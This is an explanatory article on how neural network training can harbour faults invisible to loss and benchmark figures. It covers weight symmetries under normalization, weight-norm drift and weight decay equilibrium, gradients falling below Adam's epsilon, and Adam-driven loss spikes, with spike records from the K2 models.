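# Hidden Faults in Neural Network Weights That Loss and Benchmarks Miss During Training

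## How a network can change inside while its scores stay the same

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have billions of them. Training sets the weights through a long series of small corrections. Engineers follow its progress through a few summary figures, which measure how well the network predicts text, how large the corrections are, and how it scores on tests. These few figures cannot determine the values of billions of weights. A hidden anomaly is an abnormal change inside the network or its training process that does not show up in any of these figures when it occurs. The change can be in the weights, in the activations (the intermediate numbers that the network computes from an input), or in the state of the optimizer. Some hidden anomalies have ended in ruined training runs, others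 are harmless, and a few are useful.

### A training step and the figures engineers watch

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. At each training step, the network predicts every next token in a batch of text, and the loss measures how poor the predictions were. The loss at one position is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the token that followed. It is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Training loss is the average over the batch. Validation loss is the same average on text not used in training, and perplexity is the exponential of the average loss.

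The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The optimizer moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets how far. The overall gradient norm is the length of the whole list as a vector. Training loss, validation loss and overall gradient norm are the global metrics, the figures watched in most runs. Some teams add a little more; *K2-V2* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented language model, bases its stability analysis on loss spikes (sudden jumps in training loss), gradient norms and the norm of the parameters. Task metrics are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or exercises. Developers run benchmarks on checkpoints, the saved copies of a model in training. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes doing this at every stage of development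 to catch regressions.

Most language models train with Adam, or with AdamW, its variant with a separate weight decay. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, the first moment m and the second moment v. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, with g for the gradient, η for the learning rate and θ for the weight, one AdamW step is:

- m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
- v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
- θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η·m/(√v + ε)

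Dividing by √v gives each weight a step of roughly the same size whether its gradients are large or small. The factor (1 − ηλ) applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. β₁ and β₂ set how long the averages last, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* that two checkpoints with identical weights can take different next steps if their moments, m and v, differ.

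### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one running vector per token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes a layer as x ← x + f(x), where f contains attention and a small feed-forward network. Attention moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by a query matrix and a key matrix to get a query and a key, then compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens before it. The resulting scores determine how much is copied from each earlier token. The feed-forward network works on each token separately.

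Normalization keeps the numbers in a workable range. The usual form, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared entry) and then applies learned scaling factors. The output layer, also called the language modeling head, holds one vector per token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's vector with the final state of the stream is the token's raw score, or logit. Softmax turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. Attention also applies softmax to its own scores.

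Computers store a network's numbers with limited precision. FP32 uses 32 bits and keeps about seven significant decimal digits. BF16 uses 16 bits and covers the same range with only two or three digits, but it runs faster and takes less memory. A weight matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions. These stretch factors are its singular values, and the largest is the spectral norm. For example, a matrix that triples one direction and leaves the other unchanged has singular values 3 and 1. Stable rank and effective rank summarize all the singular values by measuring how much a few directions dominate.

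### Changes that leave the function alone

Loss and benchmarks can miss faults in a network's weights for three reasons: some changes do not alter the network's outputs, averaging hides others, and some take thousands of steps to have an effect. The clearest cases are function-preserving changes, which leave every output the same in exact arithmetic.

Suppose a layer has a single input equal to 1 and two weights, 3 and 4, and is followed by RMSNorm with its learned factors set to 1. The layer produces the vector (3, 4), which RMSNorm divides by its root mean square, 3.54, to give (0.85, 1.13). Multiplying both weights by 10 changes the vector to (30, 40) and its root mean square to 35.4, so the normalized output is still (0.85, 1.13). The loss and all benchmark scores therefore stay the same.

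Multiplying the weights by ten makes the gradient a tenth as large. Raising the first weight from 3 to 3.1 lifts the first output by 0.0178, while raising the enlarged weight from 30 to 30.1 lifts it by 0.0018. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, the paper that introduced RMSNorm, proved that scaling the weight matrix by δ leaves the output unchanged and divides the matrix's gradient by δ. Under plain gradient descent with the same learning rate, the enlarged weights therefore take steps a tenth as long. Because they are also ten times as big, they move a hundred times more slowly relative to their size. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, derived this effect and found that Adam removes only part of it. Adam cancels the smaller gradient but not the larger weight, which leaves a tenfold slowdown.

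The invariance holds only if the whole matrix grows by one factor; scaling single rows changes the output. Real normalization layers also add a small constant inside the square root, and *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) notes that the invariance holds when that constant is negligible. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) lists biases, residual connections, weight decay and the last unnormalized layer as things that break the invariance, so it is only approximate in a full transformer.

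The second example concerns softmax. Suppose a vocabulary has eleven tokens, the first with logit 0.5 and the other ten with logit 0. The first token's probability is e^0.5/(e^0.5 + 10), or 0.142. If we add 128 to every logit, each exponential grows by a factor of e^128, which cancels between the numerator and denominator, so the probability is still 0.142.

The shift has no effect in exact arithmetic, but BF16 cannot store 128.5 because it represents only whole numbers between 128 and 256. The first logit rounds to 128, so all eleven tokens tie and the first token's probability drops to 1/11, or 0.091. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) use these logits, taken from earlier work, to explain how large logits destabilize training.

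A third kind of change trades scale between two matrices. Attention scores depend on the query and key matrices only through their product, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the scores unchanged. More generally, the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) shows that each attention head allows one such exchange for every invertible matrix of the right size. These exchanges can still affect training. Suppose a network uses two numbers, a and b, only through their product ab. One copy starts at (1, 1) and another at (10, 0.1), so both compute 1. If Adam lowers each number by 0.01, the products become 0.980 and 0.899, and the two copies no longer agree. Kim (2026) proved in *Same Function, Different Trajectory* that no standard optimizer avoids this while both copies share a learning rate.

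The loss does not correct such drift. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) explains why, using one framework for all three kinds of change. The loss is flat along a direction that preserves the function, so the gradient has no component in that direction. For the softmax shift, this means that the gradients of the affected weights sum to zero, and for the scaling before a normalization layer, that the gradient is perpendicular to the weights. Finite step size, Adam's rescaling of the gradient and rounding can still move the weights along such a direction.

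The overall gradient norm responds to some of these changes, but that makes it harder to interpret. Kim (2026) proved in *Same Function, Different Gradients* that rescaling paired matrices can make gradient scores arbitrarily large without changing any prediction. A rising norm may therefore reflect a problem, or only how the network divides scale between its matrices.

### Averages over tokens and layers

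Other changes alter the outputs, but averaging hides them. In the most direct demonstration, Liu and colleagues took a language model with 76.8 million parameters at step 2,000 of training, made a copy with a perturbation of size 10⁻⁵ in the weights, and trained both on the same batches. After 200 steps, the two disagreed on the most likely next token at 35.7% of positions and on 16.2% of benchmark answers, while validation loss stayed nearly the same. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, 28 of 200 answers had changed but accuracy was still 56.0%, so 14 answers must have gone from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right.

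In many predictions, two tokens have almost equal probability. A small shift can then change which one ranks first while barely changing the probability of the correct token, which is all the loss depends on. The effect varied widely. The same perturbation at step 4,000 changed no PIQA answers, and in OLMo-1B, an open model about twenty times larger, the two copies disagreed on only 2.3% of next-token predictions. The perturbed copy was no worse than the original, so the experiment is evidence that the metrics are coarse, but not yet that the perturbation does damage.

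Combining measurements across layers can hide a change just as thoroughly. If a network has 100 weight matrices, each with a gradient norm of 1, the overall norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, √100, or 10. If the gradient norm of one matrix doubles, the overall norm rises to √103, or about 10.15. That 1.5% rise is too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between batches.

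### The delay between fault and effect

A fault can also be too small to matter when it begins. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, studied errors in FlashAttention, a widely used fast implementation of attention. They separate errors that always push in the same direction from errors that scatter around zero. Over n samples, the consistent part grows in proportion to n, while the scattered part grows in proportion to √n. If both start at the same size, the consistent part is ten times as large as the scattered part after 100 samples and 100 times as large after 10,000.

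They then deliberately reduced the precision of the backward pass in a model with 8 billion parameters. Here, a weight update (ΔW) is the difference between a weight matrix now and the same matrix a fixed number of steps earlier. In one run, the singular values of the weight updates began to differ from those of a healthy run about 4,000 steps before the loss started rising. During those steps, the loss and gradient norm were both still falling.

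The delay between a change inside the network and its effect on the loss can last most of a run. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) trained 404-million-parameter models on 96 billion tokens, about twelve times the amount usually considered optimal for that size. Two runs with different learning rates had nearly identical loss curves until most of the computing budget had been used. Then the loss of the run with the higher rate began to rise and never recovered. Chen and colleagues call this a time-bomb spike.

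### Measurements with and without data

Before these experiments, Schürholt and Borth (2020) argued in *An Investigation of the Weight Space to Monitor the Training Progress* that loss and accuracy do not necessarily reveal important changes, such as a newly learned bias against one class. They proposed monitoring the weights directly to decide when to repeat expensive safety tests on deployed networks that continue to train. They trained two sets of 250 tiny networks on images of handwritten digits and tracked the weights from one pass over the data to the next. Each network's weights followed a separate path, and in one of the two sets, the distances between checkpoints were enough to recover about 70% of their order. They suggested that a bend in the path might indicate a change in the data, but they did not test this, and their networks, with about 2,000 weights each, were far smaller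 than a language model.

Schürholt and Borth also distinguished measurements by whether they require data. Anyone with the checkpoints can compute norms, singular values and weight updates from the stored weights alone. Logits, attention scores and massive activations (single extreme values in the residual stream) exist only when someone passes data through the network, and their values depend on the data chosen. The optimizer state needs no data either, but released models often come without it. This omission matters because when Liu and colleagues perturbed Adam's moments instead of the weights, the runs diverged by about as much.

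Neither reading the weights nor running data through the network is enough on its own. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router scores several sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. Huang and colleagues show that adding the same vector to every expert's router weights makes those weights look more alike without changing which experts each token goes to. A monitor that reads only weights could therefore raise a false alarm. Tests on data can miss a real change. If the query matrix has grown and the key matrix has shrunk to match, the attention scores stay exactly the same, so no input text will reveal the imbalance.

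### Telling a fault from a harmless peculiarity

An unusual weight matrix is not necessarily a problem. Checking whether the anomaly precedes a failure, whether removing it prevents the failure, and whether it makes the model fragile to later changes can help show if it is.

Timing is the easiest evidence to check but also the weakest. Many quantities drift during a run, and some will have changed before any given failure, so healthy runs are needed for comparison. *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (2025) found that the levels and trends of several common indicators, including the spectral norm and stable rank of the weights, depended so strongly on the architecture and the type of failure that a value that indicated trouble in one model could be normal in another.

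Removing an imbalance between weights comes closer to establishing that it causes harm. Kim trained a 123.8-million-parameter model, reset its optimizer and rescaled its paired matrices to unbalance them, which changed validation loss by less than 0.0001. After 5,000 more steps, the altered model had a perplexity of 24.62, against 20.84 for an untouched control. Versions that periodically restored the balance finished at 20.85, so removing the imbalance prevented the damage. However, Kim had created this imbalance deliberately. In an ordinary run of a 101-million-parameter model, the logarithm of the ratio between query and key norms reached only about 0.15, compared with about 3 after a deliberate edit, and correcting it made no measurable difference. In the public model Pythia 410M, query and key norms drifted apart by a factor of up to about 6 in deep layers, a logarithm of roughly 1.8,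 which is between those two values.

A good intervention also separates the fault from whatever accompanies it. When Chen and colleagues varied numerical precision in smaller models, the output logits grew in both BF16 and FP32, but only the BF16 runs failed. The failure therefore required coarse rounding as well as logit growth.

Fragility matters after training, when developers fine-tune a model on narrower data, store it with fewer bits or remove parts of it. Kim wrote the weights of one sentiment classifier in two ways that gave identical predictions, then removed 22 attention heads from each version according to the size of their gradients. The two selections differed in four heads. One pruned model classified 94.84% of the validation sentences correctly and the other 50.92%, about the rate expected from guessing between two labels. This was the largest gap in 14 such comparisons, and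 the weakness depended on the pruning rule as much as on the weights. Under a rule unaffected by how the paired matrices share their scale, both versions lost the same heads.

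## Growth and shrinkage of weight norms

The norm of a weight matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so it measures the overall size of the weights. Where normalization makes the loss independent of this size, the norm can drift for thousands of steps, which changes how fast the network learns.

### Why weights grow while the loss falls

Let w be the weights of a layer followed by normalization, written as one long vector, and let g be the gradient of the loss L. Such weights are scale-invariant: L(cw) = L(w) for every positive number c. Differentiating both sides with respect to c at c = 1 gives the first line below, and the second follows from it by Pythagoras' theorem:

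- w·g = 0
- ‖w − ηg‖² = ‖w‖² + η²‖g‖²

The gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector, so every plain gradient step lengthens the vector, whether or not the step lowers the loss. If the vector has length 5 and the step has length 0.5, the new length is √25.25, or about 5.025.

The step turns w by an angle of about η‖g‖/‖w‖, which is proportional to η/‖w‖² because the gradient shrinks as the weights grow. Under Adam, the angle is proportional to η/‖w‖. In both cases larger weights turn more slowly, as described earlier. Van Laarhoven calls η/‖w‖² and η/‖w‖ the effective learning rate for their respective optimizers.

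These rules also determine how fast the norm grows. With a constant learning rate and no weight decay, each Adam step adds about the same amount to ‖w‖², so the norm grows in proportion to √t after t steps. (Noise in the gradients makes Adam's steps nearly perpendicular to the weights on average.) Under plain gradient descent, the steps shorten as the weights grow, so the norm grows in proportion to the fourth root of t. In both cases the effective learning rate falls as 1/√t, even though the set learning rate is constant.

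### The balance that weight decay sets

Because weight decay shrinks the weights by a fixed fraction at each step, it removes more from long vectors than from short ones, and at some length it exactly offsets the growth. *Rotational Equilibrium* calculates this length for AdamW by treating the gradients as pure noise. For a vector of C weights, an average step has this effect:

- ‖w‖² ← (1 − ηλ)²‖w‖² + η²C

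The norm settles at about √(ηC/2λ). From then on, w turns by about √(2ηλ(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)) radians per step. Neither formula contains the loss or the size of the gradients. With η = 0.0003, λ = 0.1 and β₁ = 0.9, the root mean square of the weights settles at 0.039 and w turns by a tenth of a degree per step. The squared norm closes about 63% of the gap to its final value every 17,000 steps.

The formulas predicted the behavior of a variety of real networks well, even though real gradients are not pure noise. They imply that a matrix's norm will grow if it starts below its equilibrium and shrink if it starts above, even in a healthy run. The equilibrium falls with the learning rate, so lowering the learning rate late in training can by itself make norms start to fall.

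### What norms did in real runs

Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, found that the weight norm grew in proportion to √t across 104 checkpoints of T5-base, a Google language model with 220 million parameters. The fit was almost perfect, and the norm grew faster in later layers. To check the explanation, they measured the cosine similarity between each update and the current weights, which is zero when the two are perpendicular. It rose to about 0.15 early in training and then fell back toward zero. In small models trained with AdamW, norms still grew at PyTorch's default weight decay of 0.01, but much stronger decay prevented growth.

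*Basic facts about language models during training* (Conjecture, 2023) later reported a different pattern in the feed-forward weights of public Pythia models with 19 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The weight norms grew quickly at first, peaked between steps 20,000 and 40,000 of about 140,000, and then declined, though less in the larger models. Conjecture suspected that weight decay caused the decline. It also suggested that the scaling factors in the normalization layers, which usually have no weight decay, might grow to compensate for the shrinking matrices. This would leave the outputs unchanged, but Conjecture did not test whether it happened.

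The 70-billion-parameter model in *K2-V2* followed the same course. Its parameter norm peaked near step 200,000 of 1.25 million and then declined, more slowly toward the end. The developers found the same pattern in AdamW runs from an optimizer study published in 2025. The equilibrium formula accounts for the slowdown. At the peak learning rate, the squared norm closes 63% of its gap to equilibrium in about 67,000 steps. At the final rate, a hundredth of the peak, that would take 6.7 million steps, more than five times the length of the run.

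The K2 developers had planned to lower the learning rate to zero, but during the run they saw that both the loss and the parameter norm stopped changing once the rate fell below 1% of its peak, so they held it at 1%. Their gradient norm peaked about halfway through training and then fell, whereas gradient norms usually rise toward the end. They did not explain why.

The total weight norm grew in T5 and shrank in K2-V2, and both models were successful, so the direction of change is a poor test of whether training is healthy. The norm can also shrink when training is unstable. *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints* (Merrill, 2024) examined OLMo 7B 0724, an open model from the research institute Ai2 that had been unstable during training. The total norm of its weight matrices, excluding the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input), fell throughout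 training, while the largest individual weights moved further from the median.

Merrill then passed 500 documents through each checkpoint. Activations shrank in every layer except the last and were smallest in the early layers. A few coordinates grew instead. By the end of training, ten activations in the embedding layer exceeded the whole range seen at initialization, while each layer after the twelfth had at most one.

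Both changes could plausibly destabilize training. When the input to a normalization layer halves, the gradient passed back through the layer doubles, so small embeddings can receive large gradients. This is the reverse of the slowdown that large weights cause. Very large values can produce rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic. But the analysis covers a single run, with no stable run for comparison and no intervention to keep the embeddings large or remove the outliers. Merrill wrote only that these dynamics "may explain" the instability. The measurements show that the changes occurred in a run that had problems, but they don't establish that the changes caused those problems.

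### Gradients that fall below Adam's epsilon

*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu et al., 2023) reports the opposite failure, in which gradients become too small. The constant ε in Adam's denominator is usually 10⁻⁸. For a steady gradient of size g, Adam's step is proportional to g/(g + ε), which is 0.99 when g is 10⁻⁶, 0.5 when g is 10⁻⁸ and 0.09 when g is 10⁻⁹. With gradients that small, the layer barely learns, while weight decay continues to shrink its weights at full strength.

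Gradients can shrink to this level as the network's activations and weights grow. As the residual stream grows, the final normalization layer divides the gradient passed back to earlier layers by a larger number. Larger weights have a similar effect. Van Laarhoven showed that making scale-invariant weights ten times larger affects Adam in the same way as making ε ten times larger, and also lowers the effective learning rate.

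Wortsman and colleagues measured the root mean square of the gradient in the first feed-forward layer of models of many sizes. It fell as models grew and as the learning rate rose, and approached 10⁻⁸, the default ε, at the top of both ranges. They then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3 with different values of ε. With the default, updates shrank once the gradients reached ε. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss and reduced the collapse of the gradients, while raising it to 10⁻⁶ made the loss diverge. Because only ε differed between runs, this is much stronger evidence of cause than the OLMo analysis. However, the learning rate was 2,000 times the peak rate of K2-V2, and the effect was weaker in smaller models and at lower learning rates.

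The usual checks would not detect this failure. Gradient clipping scales the gradient down when its overall norm exceeds a limit, which was 1 in these runs. If every entry of the gradient in a 4.8-billion-parameter model were 10⁻⁸, the overall norm would be about 0.0007, far below the limit. Engineers could mistake such a low norm for a sign that training was nearly complete. The loss at the default ε was higher than necessary, but this was clear only from comparison with the run that used a smaller ε. A direct check is to compare the gradient's root mean square in each layer with ε.

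### Can a rising norm be healthy?

A growing norm may be part of normal learning. Van Laarhoven acknowledged that a falling effective learning rate is often desirable, since most training schedules lower the rate on purpose. But he worried that this decline is hard to control and depends heavily on the first steps of training, which makes results harder to reproduce.

Merrill and colleagues went further and argued that growth helps determine what a transformer learns. Multiplying all the weights by a large number pushes softmax toward all-or-nothing choices, so an attention head attends only to the highest-scoring positions, or equally to all positions if their scores tie. They called a network at this limit saturated. To see how close real models come to it, they multiplied the weights of several pretrained models by 1,000 and compared the internal vectors before and after. In the final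 layers of T5 and XLNet, the cosine similarity was at least 0.9. In their own small models, most attention heads attended either to about one position, which is useful for retrieving a particular token, or evenly to the whole text, which is useful for counting. But they did not train comparable models without norm growth, so it is unclear whether the growth was necessary.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested in *HyperTransfer* whether the norm of scale-invariant weights matters apart from its effect on the effective learning rate. They modified a small GPT-2-style model so that all its hidden weight matrices were exactly scale-invariant, then trained it with free norms and with fixed norms. When each setup was tuned separately, the loss fell faster at first with free norms but ended lower with fixed norms. They then adjusted the fixed-norm run at every step to match the effective learning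 rate of the free-norm run, and rescaled its gradients so that the optimizer's running average matched too. The two loss curves became nearly identical, and the same method also worked in reverse.

So in these layers, growth is harmful only if it produces a bad learning-rate schedule or weakens the updates through ε. Growth can change the schedule substantially. In one comparison by Yuan and colleagues, the learning rate was meant to end at 0.1 times its peak, but with free norms the effective rate ended at 0.047 times its peak. The ratio of update size to weight size, ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, is therefore more informative than the norm alone. This argument does not apply to weights whose size directly changes the outputs, such as those of the output layer.

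### Fixing the norm or predicting it

Developers can also remove the drift by holding the norm constant. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Hyperball, which adds this constraint to an existing optimizer. Hyperball rescales the optimizer's update to have norm R, the initial norm of the weight matrix W. It multiplies the rescaled update by the learning rate, subtracts the result from W, and rescales W to norm R. The learning rate then directly sets the size of each step relative to W, and matrices trained this way need no weight decay.

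Wen and colleagues combined Hyperball with Muon, an optimizer that makes all the singular values of an update equal. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW would have needed 20–30% more training text to reach the same loss as this combination, but only about 10% more to match Muon with ordinary weight decay. Hyperball also made the learning rate easier to choose, because the best value varied by a factor of about 1.4 across a wide range of depths, compared with 3 to 4 for the versions with weight decay. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) similarly reports that, with constrained norms and a different optimizer, the best learning rate stayed roughly constant across widths in longer runs.

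A matrix can change abnormally even while its overall norm stays constant. For example, if a matrix with 4,096 equal singular values moved all its weight into a single direction, its spectral norm could rise 64-fold with no change in its overall norm. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) describes optimizers that fix the spectral norm instead. Wen and colleagues chose to fix the overall norm partly because it takes much less computation, and they suggest using the stable rank to check whether this constraint is close enough to fixing the spectral norm. They also leave embeddings and normalization factors unconstrained, so embeddings could still shrink as they did in OLMo.

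Another approach is to predict the normal range of the weight norm and watch for departures from it. Ryu and Han (2025) did this in *Summer-22B* while training a video-generation model at the company fal. They used maximal update parameterization (μP), a set of rules for adjusting initial weights and learning rates to the width of each layer. The theory behind μP also predicts how gradients, weight norms and update sizes should develop during training, and Ryu and Han call the predicted range the "μP band." They recorded all three quantities for every layer at each validation checkpoint and treated a departure from the band as an early warning.

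Ryu and Han's evidence consists of plots of a healthy run, whose norms change smoothly inside the band, and an unhealthy one, whose norms leave it. They do not report how early the warning came or how often healthy runs set it off. Their optimizer rescales each row of most weight matrices to length 1, so only the norms of exempt layers can drift. Some exempt layers adjust the scale of signals inside the network, and Ryu and Han expect the parameters of these layers to leave the band even in healthy runs. For the rescaled matrices, a warning would have to come from the gradients or update sizes.

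A norm can also help show whether a run's learning rate and batch size are well chosen. *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025) compared combinations of the two across models and datasets of different sizes. The best combinations all gave the output layer the same operator norm, a measure of how much a matrix can stretch its input. A run with a different norm therefore has settings that could be better, but matching the norm does not guarantee good settings. Why the same value works at every scale is still an open question.

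## Loss spikes and the optimizer state behind them

A loss spike is visible on the loss curve, but its cause can build up unseen. The model may still be damaged after the curve returns to normal.

The best-known early record of loss spikes comes from PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model that Google described in 2022. Its loss spiked about 20 times during training. When the developers replayed the batches from around the spikes, starting from other checkpoints, the spikes did not recur. The spikes therefore required a particular state of the network and its optimizer in combination with those batches, and not just bad text.

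*K2-Horizon* allows a similar comparison. Two of its models, with 3.7 billion and 36 billion parameters, saw the same batches at every step and had the same peak learning rate. The smaller model's loss spiked 226 times and the larger model's 33 times. Their architectures differ, so the comparison does not isolate a cause, but it does show that the training text alone does little to determine how often the loss spikes.

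### How Adam can cause a spike

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, trace spikes to v, Adam's running average of squared gradients. Their argument starts with a single weight θ and the loss ½hθ², where h is the curvature. The gradient is hθ, so a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η gives:

- θ ← (1 − ηh)θ

If h is below 2/η, the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1 and θ shrinks toward the minimum. If h is above 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. Adam divides the gradient by √v. Leaving out momentum and the small constant ε, its step is:

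- θ ← (1 − ηh/√v)θ

Now h/√v has to stay below 2/η. Bai and colleagues call this quantity the preconditioned curvature, and it can rise while h stays the same, because v can fall. A spike then develops in five stages:

1. The loss falls steadily and the gradients shrink.
2. v falls too, but slowly, because it still contains the large gradients of earlier steps. Once g² is much smaller than v, the update of v reduces to v ← β₂v, a drop of 0.1% per step at β₂ = 0.999.
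3. h/√v passes 2/η. The weight begins to overshoot, and the gradient grows with every step.
4. v keeps falling until g² exceeds v, so Adam's effective step size goes on growing just when it should shrink. The loss jumps.
5. The large gradients finally push v up, h/√v drops below 2/η, and the loss falls again.

The delay in the fourth stage determines whether the loss wobbles or spikes. Suppose that β₂ = 0.999 and the gradient g is a hundredth of √v when the threshold is crossed. The gradient then takes about 100 steps to catch up with √v, and the loss rises about 9,000-fold in that time.

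Momentum raises the threshold by a factor of (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), which is 19 at the usual β₁ of 0.9. With h = 1, a spike should therefore begin when η/√v reaches 38, and Bai and colleagues observed almost exactly this value at every learning rate they tried. In one run with β₂ = 0.99, the preconditioned curvature crossed the threshold at step 782, but v did not start rising until step 845. With β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, v followed the gradient closely, and the loss oscillated without spiking.

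The curvature is constant in this example, so the older explanation, that the loss surface curves more sharply where the loss is lower, cannot account for these spikes. Sharper curvature may still contribute to spikes in real networks, and Bai and colleagues leave open how to separate the two effects.

### Tests in real networks

Curvature differs by direction, so the largest preconditioned curvature can exceed 2/η while the loss continues to fall, because the weights are still improving in the other directions. Bai and colleagues therefore also measured the curvature along the gradient. In a small network trained to fit a function of 50 variables, the largest curvature passed the threshold at step 179, but the loss jumped only at step 184, when the curvature along the gradient passed it too. Raising ε to 0.1 at that moment prevented the spike. This is good evidence of cause, because a larger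 ε directly limits the effective step size.

They then trained a transformer with about 10 million parameters on synthetic reasoning problems, and its loss spiked seven times. Before each spike, v for the embeddings and the attention layers' value matrices shrank by a factor of 0.999003 per step, almost exactly the β₂ of 0.999, so the current gradients were contributing almost nothing to the average. Random variation between batches made the curvature noisy, so Bai and colleagues used a test that required it to stay above the threshold for three steps in a row. The test identified all seven spikes. But it uses the step after the one it judges, so it is better for explaining spikes than for warning of them. Retraining with β₂ = 0.9 reduced the spikes.

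The largest test used a language model with 187 million parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. The model's loss spiked repeatedly at β₂ = 0.999 and less often at lower values. Bai and colleagues closely examined one spike, between steps 14,250 and 14,400. The curvature along the gradient exceeded 2/η, and the gradients in some layers had become unusually small beforehand, as the mechanism predicts.

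The proof covers only a single weight with constant curvature, and measuring curvature takes a great deal of computation in models much larger than 200 million parameters, so it is uncertain how many of the spikes in the largest models have this cause. Many developers already set β₂ to 0.95, at which v can halve in 14 steps instead of 693, but the K2-Horizon models used this setting and still spiked hundreds of times.

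### The spike records of K2-V2 and K2-Horizon

Counting spikes requires a definition that works at any loss level. *K2-V2* compares the loss y at each step with m, the median loss over the preceding 1% of the run. It divides the difference by the typical fluctuation around that median:

- z = (y − m)/(1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median absolute deviation from m, and the factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. A step with z above 5 counts as a spike. *K2-Horizon* uses the same score, but its spikes can span several steps, starting at the first step with z above 5 and ending once z has stayed below 2 for three steps. In one example from the largest K2-Horizon model, which has 375 billion parameters, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, a z of about 15.

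When the loss spikes badly, engineers can return to an earlier checkpoint and discard the later steps. *K2-Horizon* counts spikes on both the path that led to the final model and the discarded branches. It defines a rollback as going back more than 250 steps, the interval between checkpoints.

| Run | Steps | Spikes kept | Spikes discarded | Share in first 40% of run | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
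| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 91% | 3 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 46% | 1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43% | 43 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 52% | 13 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 67% | 5 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 49% | 29 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 62% | 11 |

In K2-V2, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of training. Among the other runs, only the 0.9B model showed this pattern. Its learning rate decreased gradually, as K2-V2's did, while the remaining runs stayed at their peak rate. The developers suspect that the sustained high rate caused spikes to continue in those runs. The 375B model's later training stages fit that explanation, with a lower learning rate for most of their length and only 12 spikes in 57,000 steps. The data also changed in those stages, so the learning rate may not be the only reason.

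Both projects restarted automatically only when the loss stayed high. Every 30 minutes, the K2-Horizon monitor checked the recent losses for ten consecutive steps above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2. If it found them, it resumed the run from the last checkpoint before the high losses. A looser test, with five steps and thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, only sent engineers a notification. These thresholds are fixed loss values, so engineers have to reset them when the normal loss changes.

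A checkpoint can carry a fault before it shows in the loss. Near step 199,555 of the 375B model's first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18, and engineers resumed the run from step 199,500. Six of the ten resumes from there reached step 199,538, and five of those six spiked within the next few steps. The run got past this point only after engineers went back to step 196,000. The problem later returned, and they resumed the run more than 40 times from step 200,500 before going back to step 200,000 cleared it. If the replays used the same batches, this agrees with the PaLM result, because the text was harmless to a network that reached it in a slightly different state. It also means that the 184 discarded spikes include many repeats of the same few events.

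Large models can train with few or no loss spikes. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) shows one isolated spike in its whole run, after its developers dealt with several problems, including numerical spikes from the Muon optimizer. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports no spikes and credits its normalization layers and initial weights.

### Whether the gradient norm gives warning

The K2-Horizon developers tested whether the overall gradient norm predicts spikes in the 375B model by estimating the chance that a spike begins at each step, controlling for recent spikes and restarts. A rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the norm over the previous ten steps multiplied the odds by 1.9 in the first phase and 1.8 in the second. The norm from 11 to 100 steps earlier had no measurable effect. A rise in the last ten steps may already be part of the spike, so the developers do not count it as an independent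 warning. It would be a weak warning anyway, because on the path to the final model a spike began only about once every 2,500 steps in the first phase, and doubling those odds still leaves the chance at any step below one in a thousand.

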